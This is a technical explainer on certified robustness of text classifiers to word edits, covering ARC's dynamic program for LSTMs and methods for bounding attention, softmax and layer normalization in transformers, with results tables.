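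Running the LSTM on each of the nine sentences takes 21 steps. Sharing beginnings reduces this to 12, because the nine sentences have only 12 distinct non-empty beginnings. But the sets in the last row still grow with the number of combinations, so sharing alone isn't enough for long sentences.

### Replacing sets by boxes

ARC therefore replaces each set by the smallest box that contains it. It encloses the replacement words in a box of embeddings and merges boxes with an operation called a join, which takes the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds:

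$$[l, u] \sqcup [l', u'] = [\min(l, l'), \max(u, u')].$$

Writing α for the smallest enclosing box and putting hats on the interval versions, the recurrence becomes

$$\hat H^{S}_{i,j} = \widehat{\mathrm{LSTM}}(x_j, \hat H^{S}_{i-1,\,j-1}) \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{k} \widehat{\mathrm{LSTM}}\big(\alpha(f_k(x_{j-s_k+1:j})),\; \hat H^{S_{k\downarrow}}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k}\big).$$

Jia and colleagues use the same interval version of the LSTM step. In the example, ARC needs seven interval steps, because "film" and "movies" now share a box, as do the states after "the" and "to". An interval step takes about as much computation as two ordinary steps, so three words are too few to save much computation.

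The saving is much larger for longer sentences. Suppose a sentence has 20 words with five synonyms each, and an attacker may replace at most two. The number of sentences is

$$1 + 20 \cdot 5 + \binom{20}{2} \cdot 5^2 = 4{,}851.$$

The table needs at most 60 abstract states, one for each of the 20 positions with zero, one or two edits used. Filling it takes fewer than 100 interval steps, whereas enumeration takes 97,020 ordinary steps. For 40 words, the number of sentences rises to 19,701, but the number of abstract states doubles. More synonyms per word do not enlarge the table, because one box covers all of a word's synonyms.

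The table grows only linearly with sentence length, even though its index includes two word counts, because $j$ and $S$ determine $i$. After two deletions, for instance, the first ten words always become eight. With limits $\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_n$, each position has at most $(\delta_1 + 1) \cdots (\delta_n + 1)$ non-empty entries. Zhang et al. give a total of $O(L \cdot n \cdot \delta_1 \cdots \delta_n)$ LSTM steps for a sentence of $L$ words. This total is linear in sentence length but grows exponentially with the number of different transformations. Four transformations allowed once each and a fifth allowed twice give up to 48 entries per position.

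### What makes the table valid

Reusing a beginning requires that the next state depend on the past only through the current state, as it does in a left-to-right LSTM.

Merging must also be sound, meaning that the merged box contains every state that went into it and the interval step covers every outcome from that box. Intervals satisfy both requirements. The record $S$ determines how many edits remain. ARC merges two states only if they have the same original words still to come and the same edits still available, so one calculation can cover the continuations of both.

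Merging makes the bounds less precise. Suppose two units of the LSTM have the values (0.2, 0.8) after "to" and (0.8, 0.2) after "the". The merged box lets each unit range from 0.2 to 0.8 independently. If a later layer adds the two values, the true sum is 1 for both beginnings, but the computed interval is [0.4, 1.6]. A zonotope could store the line between the two points and give the exact sum. Zhang et al. note that ARC could use zonotopes, though they implemented it with intervals.

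This happens at every position. After ten words, the box for one deletion has to cover up to ten places where the deletion could have occurred. It therefore has to contain both the state just before the tenth word, in case that word is deleted, and states after the network has read it. If reading a word changes the state a lot, the box will be wide even though it contains only a few reachable states.

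ARC also loses precision by merging the final boxes for all the records before it checks the prediction. A verifier could avoid this loss by checking each final box separately and certifying the sentence if all of them give the same label.

### Bidirectional and tree-shaped LSTMs

For a bidirectional LSTM, ARC builds a separate table for each direction. For the right-to-left table, it reverses the sentence together with the patterns and replacements of every transformation. Both tables remain valid because each pass reads in only one direction and the two are combined only in the classifier. In *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, Zhang (2024) contrasts this with bidirectional transformers, whose loop-like dependencies rule out ARC's dynamic program.

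Combining the forward and backward passes loses some precision because their boxes don't include information about which edit produced which state. The classifier's bounds therefore have to cover a forward state from "the movie" paired with a backward state from "to movie", even though the two states come from different sentences.

Stacking bidirectional layers causes a more serious problem. At each word, the second layer receives the first layer's forward and backward states, and the backward state depends on all later words. Changing "movie" to "film" in "to the movie" therefore changes the second layer's input at "to". The second layer's state after "to" no longer depends only on that word, so from this layer onwards, the states computed for a shared beginning can't be reused exactly.

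A verifier could still keep a sound table by giving the second layer, at each word, a box that covers the backward states for every edit allowed in the rest of the sentence. But the bounds would then include impossible combinations, such as a backward state at the first word computed from "film" with one at the second word computed from "movies". Stacked one-way LSTMs avoid this problem because all their layers depend only on the words read so far.

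Some classifiers average the states at all positions, or apply attention to them, instead of using only the last one. For these classifiers, the table also needs entries for partly completed edits. If an edit swaps "to" and "the", the LSTM passes through a state where it has read "the" but not yet "to". The original table has no entry for this state because the swap isn't complete until the second word. Zhang et al. add these intermediate states, which multiplies the computation by the length of the longest replacement.

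ARC also extends to Tree-LSTMs, which combine words according to a sentence's grammatical structure. The network computes each parent's state from the states of its two children, so the table stores entries for subtrees instead of beginnings of the sentence. If a parent's entry covers two edits, ARC has to consider every way of dividing them between the children, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the product of the limits. The method doesn't need left-to-right order, as long as each part of the sentence affects the rest only through one state.

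### Results for combined edits

Zhang et al. tested one-way and bidirectional LSTMs on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They tested Tree-LSTMs on SST, which supplies grammatical trees and uses five labels. Each perturbation set let an attacker use two of three transformations up to twice each: deleting stop words, duplicating words and replacing words with synonyms. ARC training is certified training that computes the worst-case loss from the table. The comparison models were trained normally, with random edits or with HotFlip attacks.

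Each cell below gives certified accuracy followed by exhaustive accuracy, in percent. ARC computed all the certificates, including those for models trained in other ways.

| Model | Training | Deletions and synonyms | Duplications and synonyms | Deletions and duplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Normal | 4.6 / 68.9 | 0.6 / 55.1 | 1.2 / 65.2 |
| LSTM | Random edits | 5.5 / 74.4 | 0.4 / 61.5 | 0.4 / 68.3 |
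| LSTM | HotFlip | 4.3 / 74.6 | 0.0 / 62.0 | 0.0 / 68.7 |
| LSTM | ARC | 72.5 / 77.0 | 58.7 / 64.0 | 69.4 / 74.6 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Normal | 8.2 / 68.0 | 2.1 / 56.1 | 6.4 / 65.5 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Random edits | 8.7 / 72.9 | 1.3 / 59.1 | 4.6 / 68.6 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | HotFlip | 9.2 / 73.4 | 0.1 / 55.5 | 0.0 / 55.7 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | ARC | 70.9 / 77.5 | 59.8 / 66.4 | 66.2 / 71.8 |
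| Tree-LSTM | Normal | 4.1 / 33.8 | 0.0 / 17.9 | 0.0 / 25.7 |
| Tree-LSTM | Random edits | 1.4 / 36.4 | 0.0 / 23.0 | 0.0 / 29.0 |
| Tree-LSTM | HotFlip | 1.6 / 38.4 | 0.0 / 29.0 | 0.0 / 32.1 |
| Tree-LSTM | ARC | 30.9 / 41.9 | 17.1 / 37.6 | 19.2 / 40.0 |

The one-way LSTM results for duplications and synonyms include a correction from Zhang. The original program covered some sentences with three duplications when the limit was two. This error lowered the ARC-trained model's certified accuracy to 55.4%.

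The normally trained LSTM was robust on 55% to 69% of the test sentences, but ARC could certify almost none of them. After ARC training, certified accuracy came within about five points of exhaustive accuracy. The gap was six to seven points for the bidirectional LSTM, so reading in both directions reduced precision only slightly here. The one-way LSTM's accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 84.6% to between 80.2% and 82.6%.

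Tree-LSTMs had much larger gaps, from 11 to 21 points. They were also trained with a much smaller weight on the worst-case loss, at most 0.10, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for the other models. The table alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the tree structure and how much from the smaller weight.

Zhang et al. also designed a perturbation set for film reviews. It allowed one swap between phrases such as "this is" and "it's", one between phrases such as "the movie" and "this film", one deletion of "one of" before a superlative, one repeated question or exclamation mark, and two synonym swaps. On this set, an ARC-trained LSTM had 74.2% certified and 77.1% exhaustive accuracy, compared with 21.0% and 71.0% for the normally trained model.

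They tested the LSTM trained for two duplications and two synonym swaps with the limit on each type of edit set from one to five. Certified accuracy fell from 63.7% to 41.7%, while the largest perturbation set grew to about 10<sup>10</sup> sentences. Exhaustive accuracy, which they could compute only up to a limit of three, fell from 67.3% to 61.9%. Over that range, the gap between the two widened from 3.6 to 12.4 points, so most of the decline in certified accuracy came from looser bounds. These figures predate the correction for duplications, so the certified ones are probably slightly too low. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics processor.

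### Comparison with A3T

Zhang and the same two colleagues had earlier developed A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training) to make models robust to combined edits, but not to certify them. In its word-level tests, A3T used HotFlip or enumeration to search for the most harmful sentences that deletions and duplications could produce, then built boxes around those sentences to cover synonyms.

The computed loss can be too low because of the search or too high because of the boxes, so it isn't a guaranteed bound in either direction. It is useful for training but can't serve as a certificate.

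A3T's boxes are also wider than ARC's. To cover several edits at once, A3T takes every sentence $x'$ that is one edit away from the original $x$ and computes

$$v = x + (\delta_1 + \cdots + \delta_n)(x' - x).$$

It then encloses these points and $x$ in a box. If two synonym swaps are allowed, each word's box extends twice as far as its synonyms do. In ARC, a word's box only has to cover its actual replacements, because the table counts the edits. A3T's construction also requires the network's first layer to be linear apart from an added constant, which excludes recurrent networks.

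For comparison with ARC, the relevant A3T results are those for word-level convolutional networks on SST2. The table shows exhaustive accuracy in percent.

| Network and training | Deletions and synonyms | Duplications and synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, normal | 64.4 | 47.9 |
| Convolutional, A3T with HotFlip | 70.2 | 57.7 |
| Convolutional, A3T with enumeration | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| LSTM, normal | 68.9 | 55.1 |
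| LSTM, ARC | 77.0 | 64.0 |

Zhang et al. report that ARC beats the HotFlip version of A3T by 6.8 and 6.3 points, but its lead over the enumeration version is only 5.8 and 1.3. ARC's LSTM was also ahead of A3T's network before either method was applied. For duplications and synonyms, A3T with enumeration raised its network's exhaustive accuracy by 14.8 points and ARC raised the LSTM's by 8.9, so one can't conclude from the final scores that ARC is the better training method. ARC's clearer advantage is that it provides certificates, for 72.5% and 58.7% of the test sentences.

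Zhang et al. also combined the two approaches, training LSTMs with ARC's boxes for one transformation and enumeration for the other. In Zhang's corrected figures for duplications and synonyms, certified accuracy was 16.8% with boxes for duplications alone, 54.2% with boxes for synonyms alone and 58.7% with boxes for both. Exhaustive accuracy fell across the same three settings, from 66.7% to 65.4% to 64.0%, so training on more boxes made the networks easier to certify but slightly less robust.

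### Results for synonyms alone

Restricting the edits to synonyms allows comparison with more methods. On IMDB reviews with at most two synonym substitutions, a bidirectional LSTM trained with ARC had 71.0% certified accuracy and 78.2% exhaustive accuracy. A model trained by the method of Jia and colleagues had 64.8% and 68.3%, probably in large part because their method trains against any number of substitutions, which is a harder target. A model trained with ASCC, a defence that searches during training for harmful mixtures of each word's synonyms, had a higher exhaustive accuracy of 80.8%, but ARC could certify none of that model's predictions.

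For three synonym swaps on SST2, Zhang et al. cite a certifiably trained convolutional network from Huang and colleagues with 44.5% certified and 76.5% exhaustive accuracy. The ARC-trained LSTM had 73.3% certified and 77.9% exhaustive accuracy. The two networks were about equally robust, but far more of the LSTM's robustness was certified. Since the certification methods also differed, the result doesn't show that the recurrent architecture was responsible.

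Zhang et al. also compared ARC with SAFER, which uses randomized smoothing to statistically certify a majority vote over randomly altered inputs. For two swaps on IMDB, SAFER certified 86.7% of reviews and ARC 79.6%, both using an ARC-trained model. SAFER's guarantees allow a 1% chance of error and cover only substitutions, and certifying each review requires thousands of runs of the network.

The comparison with POPQORN, a verifier based on linear relaxation, used the first 100 SST2 sentences and allowed up to three synonym swaps. POPQORN had to cover a ball large enough to contain each word's synonyms, while ARC could use smaller boxes and count the swaps. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN took 12.7 minutes. On the ARC-trained LSTM, ARC certified 67% of sentences and POPQORN certified 22%, though POPQORN crashed on 45%. On the normally trained LSTM, where interval bounds are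 loose, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC only 5%.

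## How attention loosens bounds

An LSTM multiplies uncertain values at its gates a fixed number of times per word. Attention multiplies them for every pair of positions, because an edit can change the queries, keys and values. The softmax also divides by an uncertain sum. This difficulty arises in both encoders and decoders.

One attention head in an encoder, with 64-dimensional queries, keys and values, computes 25,600 products for the scores of a 20-word sentence and another 25,600 for the outputs. An LSTM with 64 units computes 3,840 gate products for the same sentence. If only one word changes, most of the factors in the first attention layer stay fixed, but from the second layer onwards both factors of almost every product are uncertain.

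### Linear bounds on a product

Suppose $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Then $x - l_x$ and $y - l_y$ are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$ gives a lower bound on $xy$, and $(x - l_x)(u_y - y) \ge 0$ gives an upper bound:

$$xy \ge l_x y + l_y (x - l_x), \qquad xy \le l_x y + u_y (x - l_x).$$

Both bounds are planes over the rectangle of possible values, so a verifier can propagate them like any other linear relaxation. The gap between $xy$ and the lower plane is $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$. It is zero along the edges $x = l_x$ and $y = l_y$ and largest at the opposite corner, where it equals the product of the two widths. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the largest gap.

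The first verifier for transformers, which Shi and colleagues published in 2020 and which most later work uses as a baseline, relies on these planes. Starting from the other corners gives a second pair:

$$xy \ge u_x y - u_y (u_x - x), \qquad xy \le u_x y - l_y (u_x - x).$$

Both pairs of linear bounds have the same average gap over the rectangle, and no other pair has a smaller one. But a small average gap doesn't guarantee a good final margin, because the margin depends on the gap near the input that comes closest to changing the prediction.

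The planes also do not account for any connection between the two factors. For example, if a position's query and key are single numbers that both equal $x$, with $x$ in [−1, 1], then the position's score with itself is $x^2$, and its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1], because it allows the query to be 1 while the key is −1.

The planes do no better than interval arithmetic. Both upper planes give the correct maximum of 1, but the lower ones become $-2x - 1$ and $2x - 1$, each of which falls to −3 at one end of the range. Their average is the constant −1, which is the interval bound. No other linear lower bound on the rectangle improves on this, because the rectangle contains the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the product is −1. A linear lower bound is at most −1 at both points, and so also at their midpoint, (0, 0).

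*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. When a verifier bounds each operation with its own linear function, the errors from the curved parts add up as if every operation reached its worst case at once, even if no input makes that happen. For a single layer of operations, this holds whatever slopes the verifier chooses.

### Choosing between the planes

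A better choice of planes can still help considerably. In the example, it raised the lower bound from −3 to −1. As Prover does with its candidate planes for LSTM gates, a verifier can take a weighted average of the two lower planes $L_1$ and $L_2$,

$$(1 - \lambda) L_1 + \lambda L_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

and adjust λ separately for each product. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, do this by gradient descent, with the final margin as the objective.

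Tests of the method used BERT-like models with one to three layers, four attention heads and hidden vectors of 256 numbers. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews from SST and business reviews from Yelp. One word's embedding could move within a ball, and the table gives the ball's average certified radii in the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Layers | Yelp, fixed planes | Yelp, adjusted planes | SST, fixed planes | SST, adjusted planes |
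|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3232 | 0.4657 | 0.4680 |
| 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2213 | 0.3291 | 0.3362 |
| 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1415 | 0.2706 | 0.2786 |

Across all the norms tested, the average radius rose by 0.3% to 10%, and the radius was larger than the baseline's in more than 85% of cases. Checking one radius for a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 seconds for the baseline.

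They also tried curved bounds. A quadratic surface can stay below $xy$ with an average gap one third smaller than that of the planes, and any plane tangent to it is a valid linear bound. However, linear propagation has to use the tangent planes, which do not keep the smaller gap. On one-layer SST models, the tangent planes gave smaller certified radii than the fixed planes.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrive at the same weighted averages by another route. The tightest lower bound that the two planes offer is whichever is higher at each point. This maximum isn't linear, but it can be written with a ReLU:

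$$\max(L_1, L_2) = L_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(L_2 - L_1).$$

As with any ReLU, a line with slope λ between 0 and 1 bounds it from below. Substituting that line gives $(1 - \lambda) L_1 + \lambda L_2$ again. This form lets us apply methods for choosing ReLU slopes to products as well.

Their models had one, two, three or six layers, eight heads and hidden vectors of 512 numbers. They also tested TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained encoder with four layers. One word could change within an $\ell_1$ ball. With optimised slopes, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times the baseline's at six layers and up to about 2.7 times for TinyBERT, but the gain was small at one layer. A rule that needs less computation, always picking one of the two planes, reached up to 1.8 times the baseline's radius at six layers but sometimes did worse than the baseline.

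These are the best individual cases, so they can't be compared directly with the averages Huang and colleagues report. Both sets of experiments do suggest that better product bounds matter more in deeper models, where looseness builds up from layer to layer.

### Bounding the softmax

Take two positions whose scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ both range over [−1, 1]. The first attention weight is

$$a_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}.$$

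The numerator is at most $e \approx 2.72$ and the denominator is at least $2e^{-1} \approx 0.74$. Bounding them separately therefore gives an upper bound of 3.69 on the weight, although no weight can exceed 1. The bound is this loose because it uses $s_1 = 1$ in the numerator and $s_1 = -1$ in the denominator.

Dividing both by $e^{s_1}$ removes this conflict:

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_2 - s_1}}.$$

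The difference $s_2 - s_1$ ranges over [−2, 2], so the weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. These limits are exact if the scores vary independently. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, note that the verifier DeepT (Bonaert and colleagues, 2021) uses this form.

Exact ranges for each weight still don't give an exact range for the output. Suppose the two positions have the values 10 and 11. Any weighted average of them lies between 10 and 11, and with these scores it lies between 10.12 and 10.88. If the verifier lets both weights vary independently from 0.12 to 0.88, it computes a range of 2.5 to 18.5.

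DeepT avoids much of this looseness by enforcing that the weights sum to one, which the verifier of Shi and colleagues doesn't do. It represents the weights as zonotopes, so the constraint becomes a linear equation that restricts their shared noise terms. In the example, substituting $a_2 = 1 - a_1$ turns the output into $11 - a_1$, whose range can be computed exactly.

DeepT also reduces the number of noise terms to keep the computation manageable. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepT as more precise but slower than CROWN-BaF, the version of Shi and colleagues' verifier that mixes forward and backward propagation. Huang and colleagues describe DeepT as faster but no more precise than backward propagation. The two comparisons probably use different versions of Shi and colleagues' verifier, since forward propagation is faster and looser than backward propagation.

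### Linear and convex bounds on a weight

The earlier verifiers split the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal, and relax each step in turn. GaLileo instead bounds each weight with one linear function of all the scores. This is possible because a weight always rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so its minimum over the box of scores is at the corner where its own score is lowest and all the others are highest.

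The lower bound starts from the exact value at that corner. For each score, GaLileo takes the edge of the box that leaves the corner and computes the slope at the corner and the average slope along the whole edge. It uses the smaller of the two, measured in the direction in which the weight grows. The upper bound starts from the opposite corner in the same way. Because GaLileo treats the scores one at a time, it needs only $2n$ cases for $n$ scores. A direct extension of older relaxations would distinguish up to $3^n$, or about 3.5 billion for 20 words.

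Wei and colleagues use curves instead of planes. Their best bounds start from the logarithm of the weight, which for the first of $K$ positions is

$$\log a_1 = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j - s_1}.$$

This function is concave, so it can serve as its own upper bound, and only the final exponential has to be replaced by a straight line. They prove that the upper bound is never looser than the one from exponentials and reciprocals, and that the lower bound is tighter for two scores. For more than two scores, the lower bound is usually tighter. In their numerical tests, the average gap of the upper bound was about half that of their own curved version of the older decomposition, and in some settings the gap of the lower bound was at most a third as large.

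Applying the published formulas to the example with two scores in [−1, 1] gives the following bounds on the first weight.

| Method | Both scores 0 | Scores 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Constant range | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| Separate linear bounds on exponentials and reciprocal | 0.21 to 0.91 | 0.41 to 1.00 |
| GaLileo | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.54 to 0.88 |
| Log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues | 0.32 to 0.67 | 0.88 to 0.88 |

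At both points, the separate linear bounds allow larger weights than the constant range does. GaLileo's bounds are much narrower in the middle, but each plane can be exact at only one end. The curves are exact at both ends. Using them directly requires convex optimisation, but a linear method can use planes tangent to them instead.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested GaLileo on transformers of different depths and widths, again using SST and Yelp and letting word embeddings move within balls. GaLileo certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as CROWN-BaF did, with a similar running time. They also certified robustness when three or more words could change at once, whereas earlier work had mostly considered one or two.

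### The exact answer for a box of scores

A verifier ultimately needs a bound on the weighted average of the values, so it doesn't have to bound each weight separately. Vertex-Softmax, the method of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solves

$$\min_{s} \; \sum_{j=1}^{K} c_j a_j(s), \qquad l_j \le s_j \le u_j,$$

exactly, where the coefficients $c_j$ are fixed numbers that stand for the values' effect on the final margin.

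Let $y_j = e^{s_j}$. If every $y_j$ except $y_i$ is fixed, the objective has the form $(c_i y_i + A)/(y_i + D)$, where $A$ and $D$ collect the fixed terms. This fraction is monotonic in $y_i$, so each score in turn can move to one end of its interval without raising the objective. The minimum is therefore at a corner of the box.

A box for $K$ scores has $2^K$ corners, but only $K + 1$ of them need to be considered when minimizing the weighted average of the coefficients. At the minimum, positions with coefficients below the average have their highest scores and those with coefficients above it have their lowest, because this puts more weight on the smaller coefficients. After sorting the coefficients, the method only has to find the split between these two groups.

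Suppose three positions have coefficients 0, 1 and 5 and scores in [−1, 1]. The weighted average of the coefficients is 2.00 when all three scores are −1, 0.64 when only the first is raised to 1, 0.79 when the first two are, and 2.00 when all three are, so the exact minimum is 0.64. Each weight on its own ranges from 0.06 to 0.79. Using only these ranges and the fact that the weights sum to one gives a looser lower bound of 0.47, at weights of 0.79, 0.15 and 0.06. No scores in [−1, 1] produce these weights, because the other two weights are equal when the first is 0.79.

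Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built the method into CROWN, a standard linear-relaxation verifier, and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. They cut each image into patches, which served as the positions, and let every pixel change by up to ε. For a model that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones using 16 patches, the method raised the share of correctly classified images that could be certified at ε = 0.03 from 20.3% to 77.8%. With 49 patches, the share rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. On the much harder task with all ten digits, it rose only from 3.3% to 12.9% at ε = 0.02.

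The gain was also smaller when more layers followed the attention. On clothing images, with a small feed-forward network after the attention layer, certified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at ε = 0.02. It rose less at ε = 0.01, from 45.6% to 48.4%, because the score intervals are narrower and a better softmax bound has less looseness to remove.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound than theirs if it knows only the coefficients and the separate score intervals. They claim exactness only for this subproblem, not for the whole transformer. In synthetic tests with 128 positions, their method left a gap of 0.54 between the certified margin and the best attack, compared with 0.68 for the log-sum-exp bounds. Neither method certified any input.

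### The extra division in layer normalization

Transformers also contain layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position. For a vector $x$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, its output is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = g_i \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon_0}} + b_i,$$

where $g_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers and $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant. Subtracting the mean is a linear step and causes no loss in a linear relaxation. The division is harder because the numerator and denominator depend on the same vector.

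The vector $(x, -x)$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $|x|$, so normalizing it gives $(1, -1)$ for any positive $x$, ignoring the constants. If $x$ ranges over [1, 3], dividing the intervals gives a range of 0.33 to 3 for the first entry. If $x$ ranges over [0.1, 3], the upper limit becomes 30. The looseness can therefore grow without limit as the lower bound on the standard deviation approaches zero.

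Computing the variance can cause even more looseness when the vector has many coordinates. If the vector can move by at most ρ in the $\ell_2$ norm, the squared movements of its coordinates add up to at most $\rho^2$. A method that bounds each coordinate separately allows every squared movement to be almost $\rho^2$ at the same time. Ataei shows that this overestimates the quadratic part of the change in variance by a factor of 767 for the 768-dimensional vectors of GPT-2 small, a causal decoder.

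Many verifiers avoid the problem by changing the network. Zhang, Shen and colleagues report that GaLileo, DeepT and the verifier of Shi and colleagues all work with transformers that omit the division by the standard deviation, and that this omission raises certification rates with little effect on the model's performance. Liu and colleagues also omit the variance from the normalization in their one- to six-layer models, and the image models used to test Vertex-Softmax have no layer normalization. A certificate for such a model doesn't apply to a standard BERT or GPT-2, where the division is part of every layer.

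### What score intervals leave out

Even an exact softmax bound can be loose if it starts from separate intervals for the scores. Suppose two positions have the same key. Their scores are always equal, because both come from the same query, so each weight is 0.5. If changing the query lets both scores range over [−1, 1], the intervals also allow the pair (1, −1), which gives a weight of 0.88. Vertex-Softmax returns this value because it is the exact maximum over this box. A verifier could avoid this error by bounding the difference between the scores directly, and the formulas of Wei and colleagues can use such tighter bounds.

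A second kind of information connects a position's score with its value, since both come from the same vector. Suppose one position has a fixed score and value of 0, while another has score $u$ and value $1 - u$, with $u$ in [−1, 1]. When its score rises, its value falls. The output is

$$\frac{1 - u}{1 + e^{-u}},$$

which is never more than 0.57. The separate ranges allow a weight of up to 0.73 and a value of up to 2, which gives a bound of 1.46. If the score and value could vary independently, the output would really reach 1.46. Any sound method that knows only the ranges has to cover that case too, so it can't return a smaller number.

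Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list two further sources of looseness that their method does not remove. It finds the worst case separately for each query position, although there may be no single input that produces all of these worst cases. The layers after the attention also need their own relaxations.

Ataei's conic method retains the connection between scores and values. It introduces a new variable for each product and requires the matrix of all these products to be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. In the earlier example, where the score is $x^2$, a variable $Y$ replaces the square, and the matrix is

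$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ x & Y \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is positive semidefinite only if $Y \ge x^2$, so $Y$ can't be negative. With the upper limit $Y \le 1$, the method recovers the true range [0, 1], which no linear bound on the rectangle could do. For an attention head, the matrix also contains the products of the weights and the changes to each position's vector. Another constraint bounds each weight from below by the exact exponential and from above by a straight line.

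Ataei tested the method separately on each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. The vector of each token the head attended to could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the vector's length. Ataei perturbed the vectors after layer normalization, so the bounds didn't have to cover the division in that step. The conic bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

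The next table shows how far two bounds overshoot the largest output a search could find. The figures are medians, as percentages of the range over which the output can vary. The first bound combines attention patterns that the score intervals allow with the highest value of each token, so it ignores the connection between patterns and values.

| Radius of the balls | Without the connection | Conic method |
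|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 32.2% | 13.5% |
| 2% | 34.9% | 21.2% |

The last two rows also include query positions with more preceding tokens, so part of the increase there may come from the longer context. In the first three rows, shrinking the perturbation hardly improves the first bound relative to the output's range, but the conic bound becomes nearly exact. Its error shrinks with the square of the radius, while the output's range shrinks only linearly.

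This precision takes a lot of computation. For one head and one output direction, the median time was 22 seconds when the head attended to 5 tokens and 382 seconds when it attended to 13. At a radius of 1%, almost all heads were in a range where several tokens compete for attention and the scores vary widely, and every method Ataei tested was loose in that range. Splitting the score intervals and bounding each part reduced the median overshoot at 1% from 8.7% to 2.0% on one prompt, with 24 solves per head.

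Any efficient method would still face some of this difficulty. Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for a single head with two tokens when the query and a key both vary in boxes. Once a score can vary by an amount between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always come within 0.5% of the output's range, unless P = NP. The hardness comes from multiplying an uncertain query by an uncertain key. The softmax doesn't cause it, since Vertex-Softmax solves the problem for a box of scores by sorting.

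The perturbation set also matters. With a fixed query, every score is a linear function of one key, and Ataei gives an algorithm that finds the worst case to any desired accuracy in polynomial time for boxes and $\ell_2$ balls. The same is true when each token has a short list of permitted replacements, as in synonym substitution, because the algorithm can try every possible query. In a whole transformer, this covers only the first attention layer, because the vectors entering the second layer depend on combinations of words and so no longer vary independently or come from short lists.

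## Why two-way context defeats prefix reuse and raises cost

ARC, the dynamic program for LSTMs, can reuse the state after the prefix "to the" because that state is the same whatever word comes next. In a bidirectional encoder, an edit at the end also changes the vectors at the beginning, so a verifier can't reuse what it computed for a shared prefix. Tight bounds also require a lot of computation, because the bound at one position has to account for uncertainty at all the others.

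### Editing the last of four tokens

This example uses an encoder with two attention layers and an input of four tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, each token is a single number, attention is the only operation, and each position gives equal weight to every position it can attend to, so each output is a plain average.

The tokens are 0, 12, 6 and 14, and the edit replaces the last one with 30. The table shows the outputs at the four positions for the encoder and for a causal decoder, in which each position averages only its own token and earlier ones.

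| Model | Fourth token | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 14 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| Encoder | 30 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Causal decoder | 14 | 0, 6, 6, 8 | 0, 3, 4, 5 |
| Causal decoder | 30 | 0, 6, 6, 12 | 0, 3, 4, 6 |

In the encoder, the edit changes the output at position one in the first layer, even though the first token is still 0. The second layer therefore receives different inputs at every position. In the causal decoder, the first three positions keep their outputs in both layers, and only the fourth needs recomputing. The same would be true with unequal weights, because a causal mask always excludes later positions.

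A small part of the encoder's work can be reused after the edit. The first three tokens add up to 18 in both inputs, and only the average changes. Similarly, after a substitution in a real encoder, the unedited words keep their first-layer queries, keys and values, and the attention scores between them stay the same. Reuse ends at the softmax because it divides by a sum over all positions. A deletion or insertion leaves less to reuse, since it also shifts the position encodings of later words.

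The earlier example, a 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word and at most two replacements, has 4,851 possible sentences. In an encoder, each of these can produce a different vector at position one after the first layer, whereas in a causal decoder, position one has only six possible vectors in any layer, one for each choice of the first word. Over all 20 positions, a decoder that reuses shared beginnings computes 34,320 vectors per layer, while an encoder, which cannot reuse them, computes 97,020.

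ARC saves much more computation than this by merging states into boxes, but merging also requires that the remaining edits affect only later steps. In an encoder, even the vector at position one depends on those edits. A verifier could store a box that covers all of them, but at early positions that box would have to cover almost the whole perturbation set. Splitting the table by the number of edits used would then help very little.

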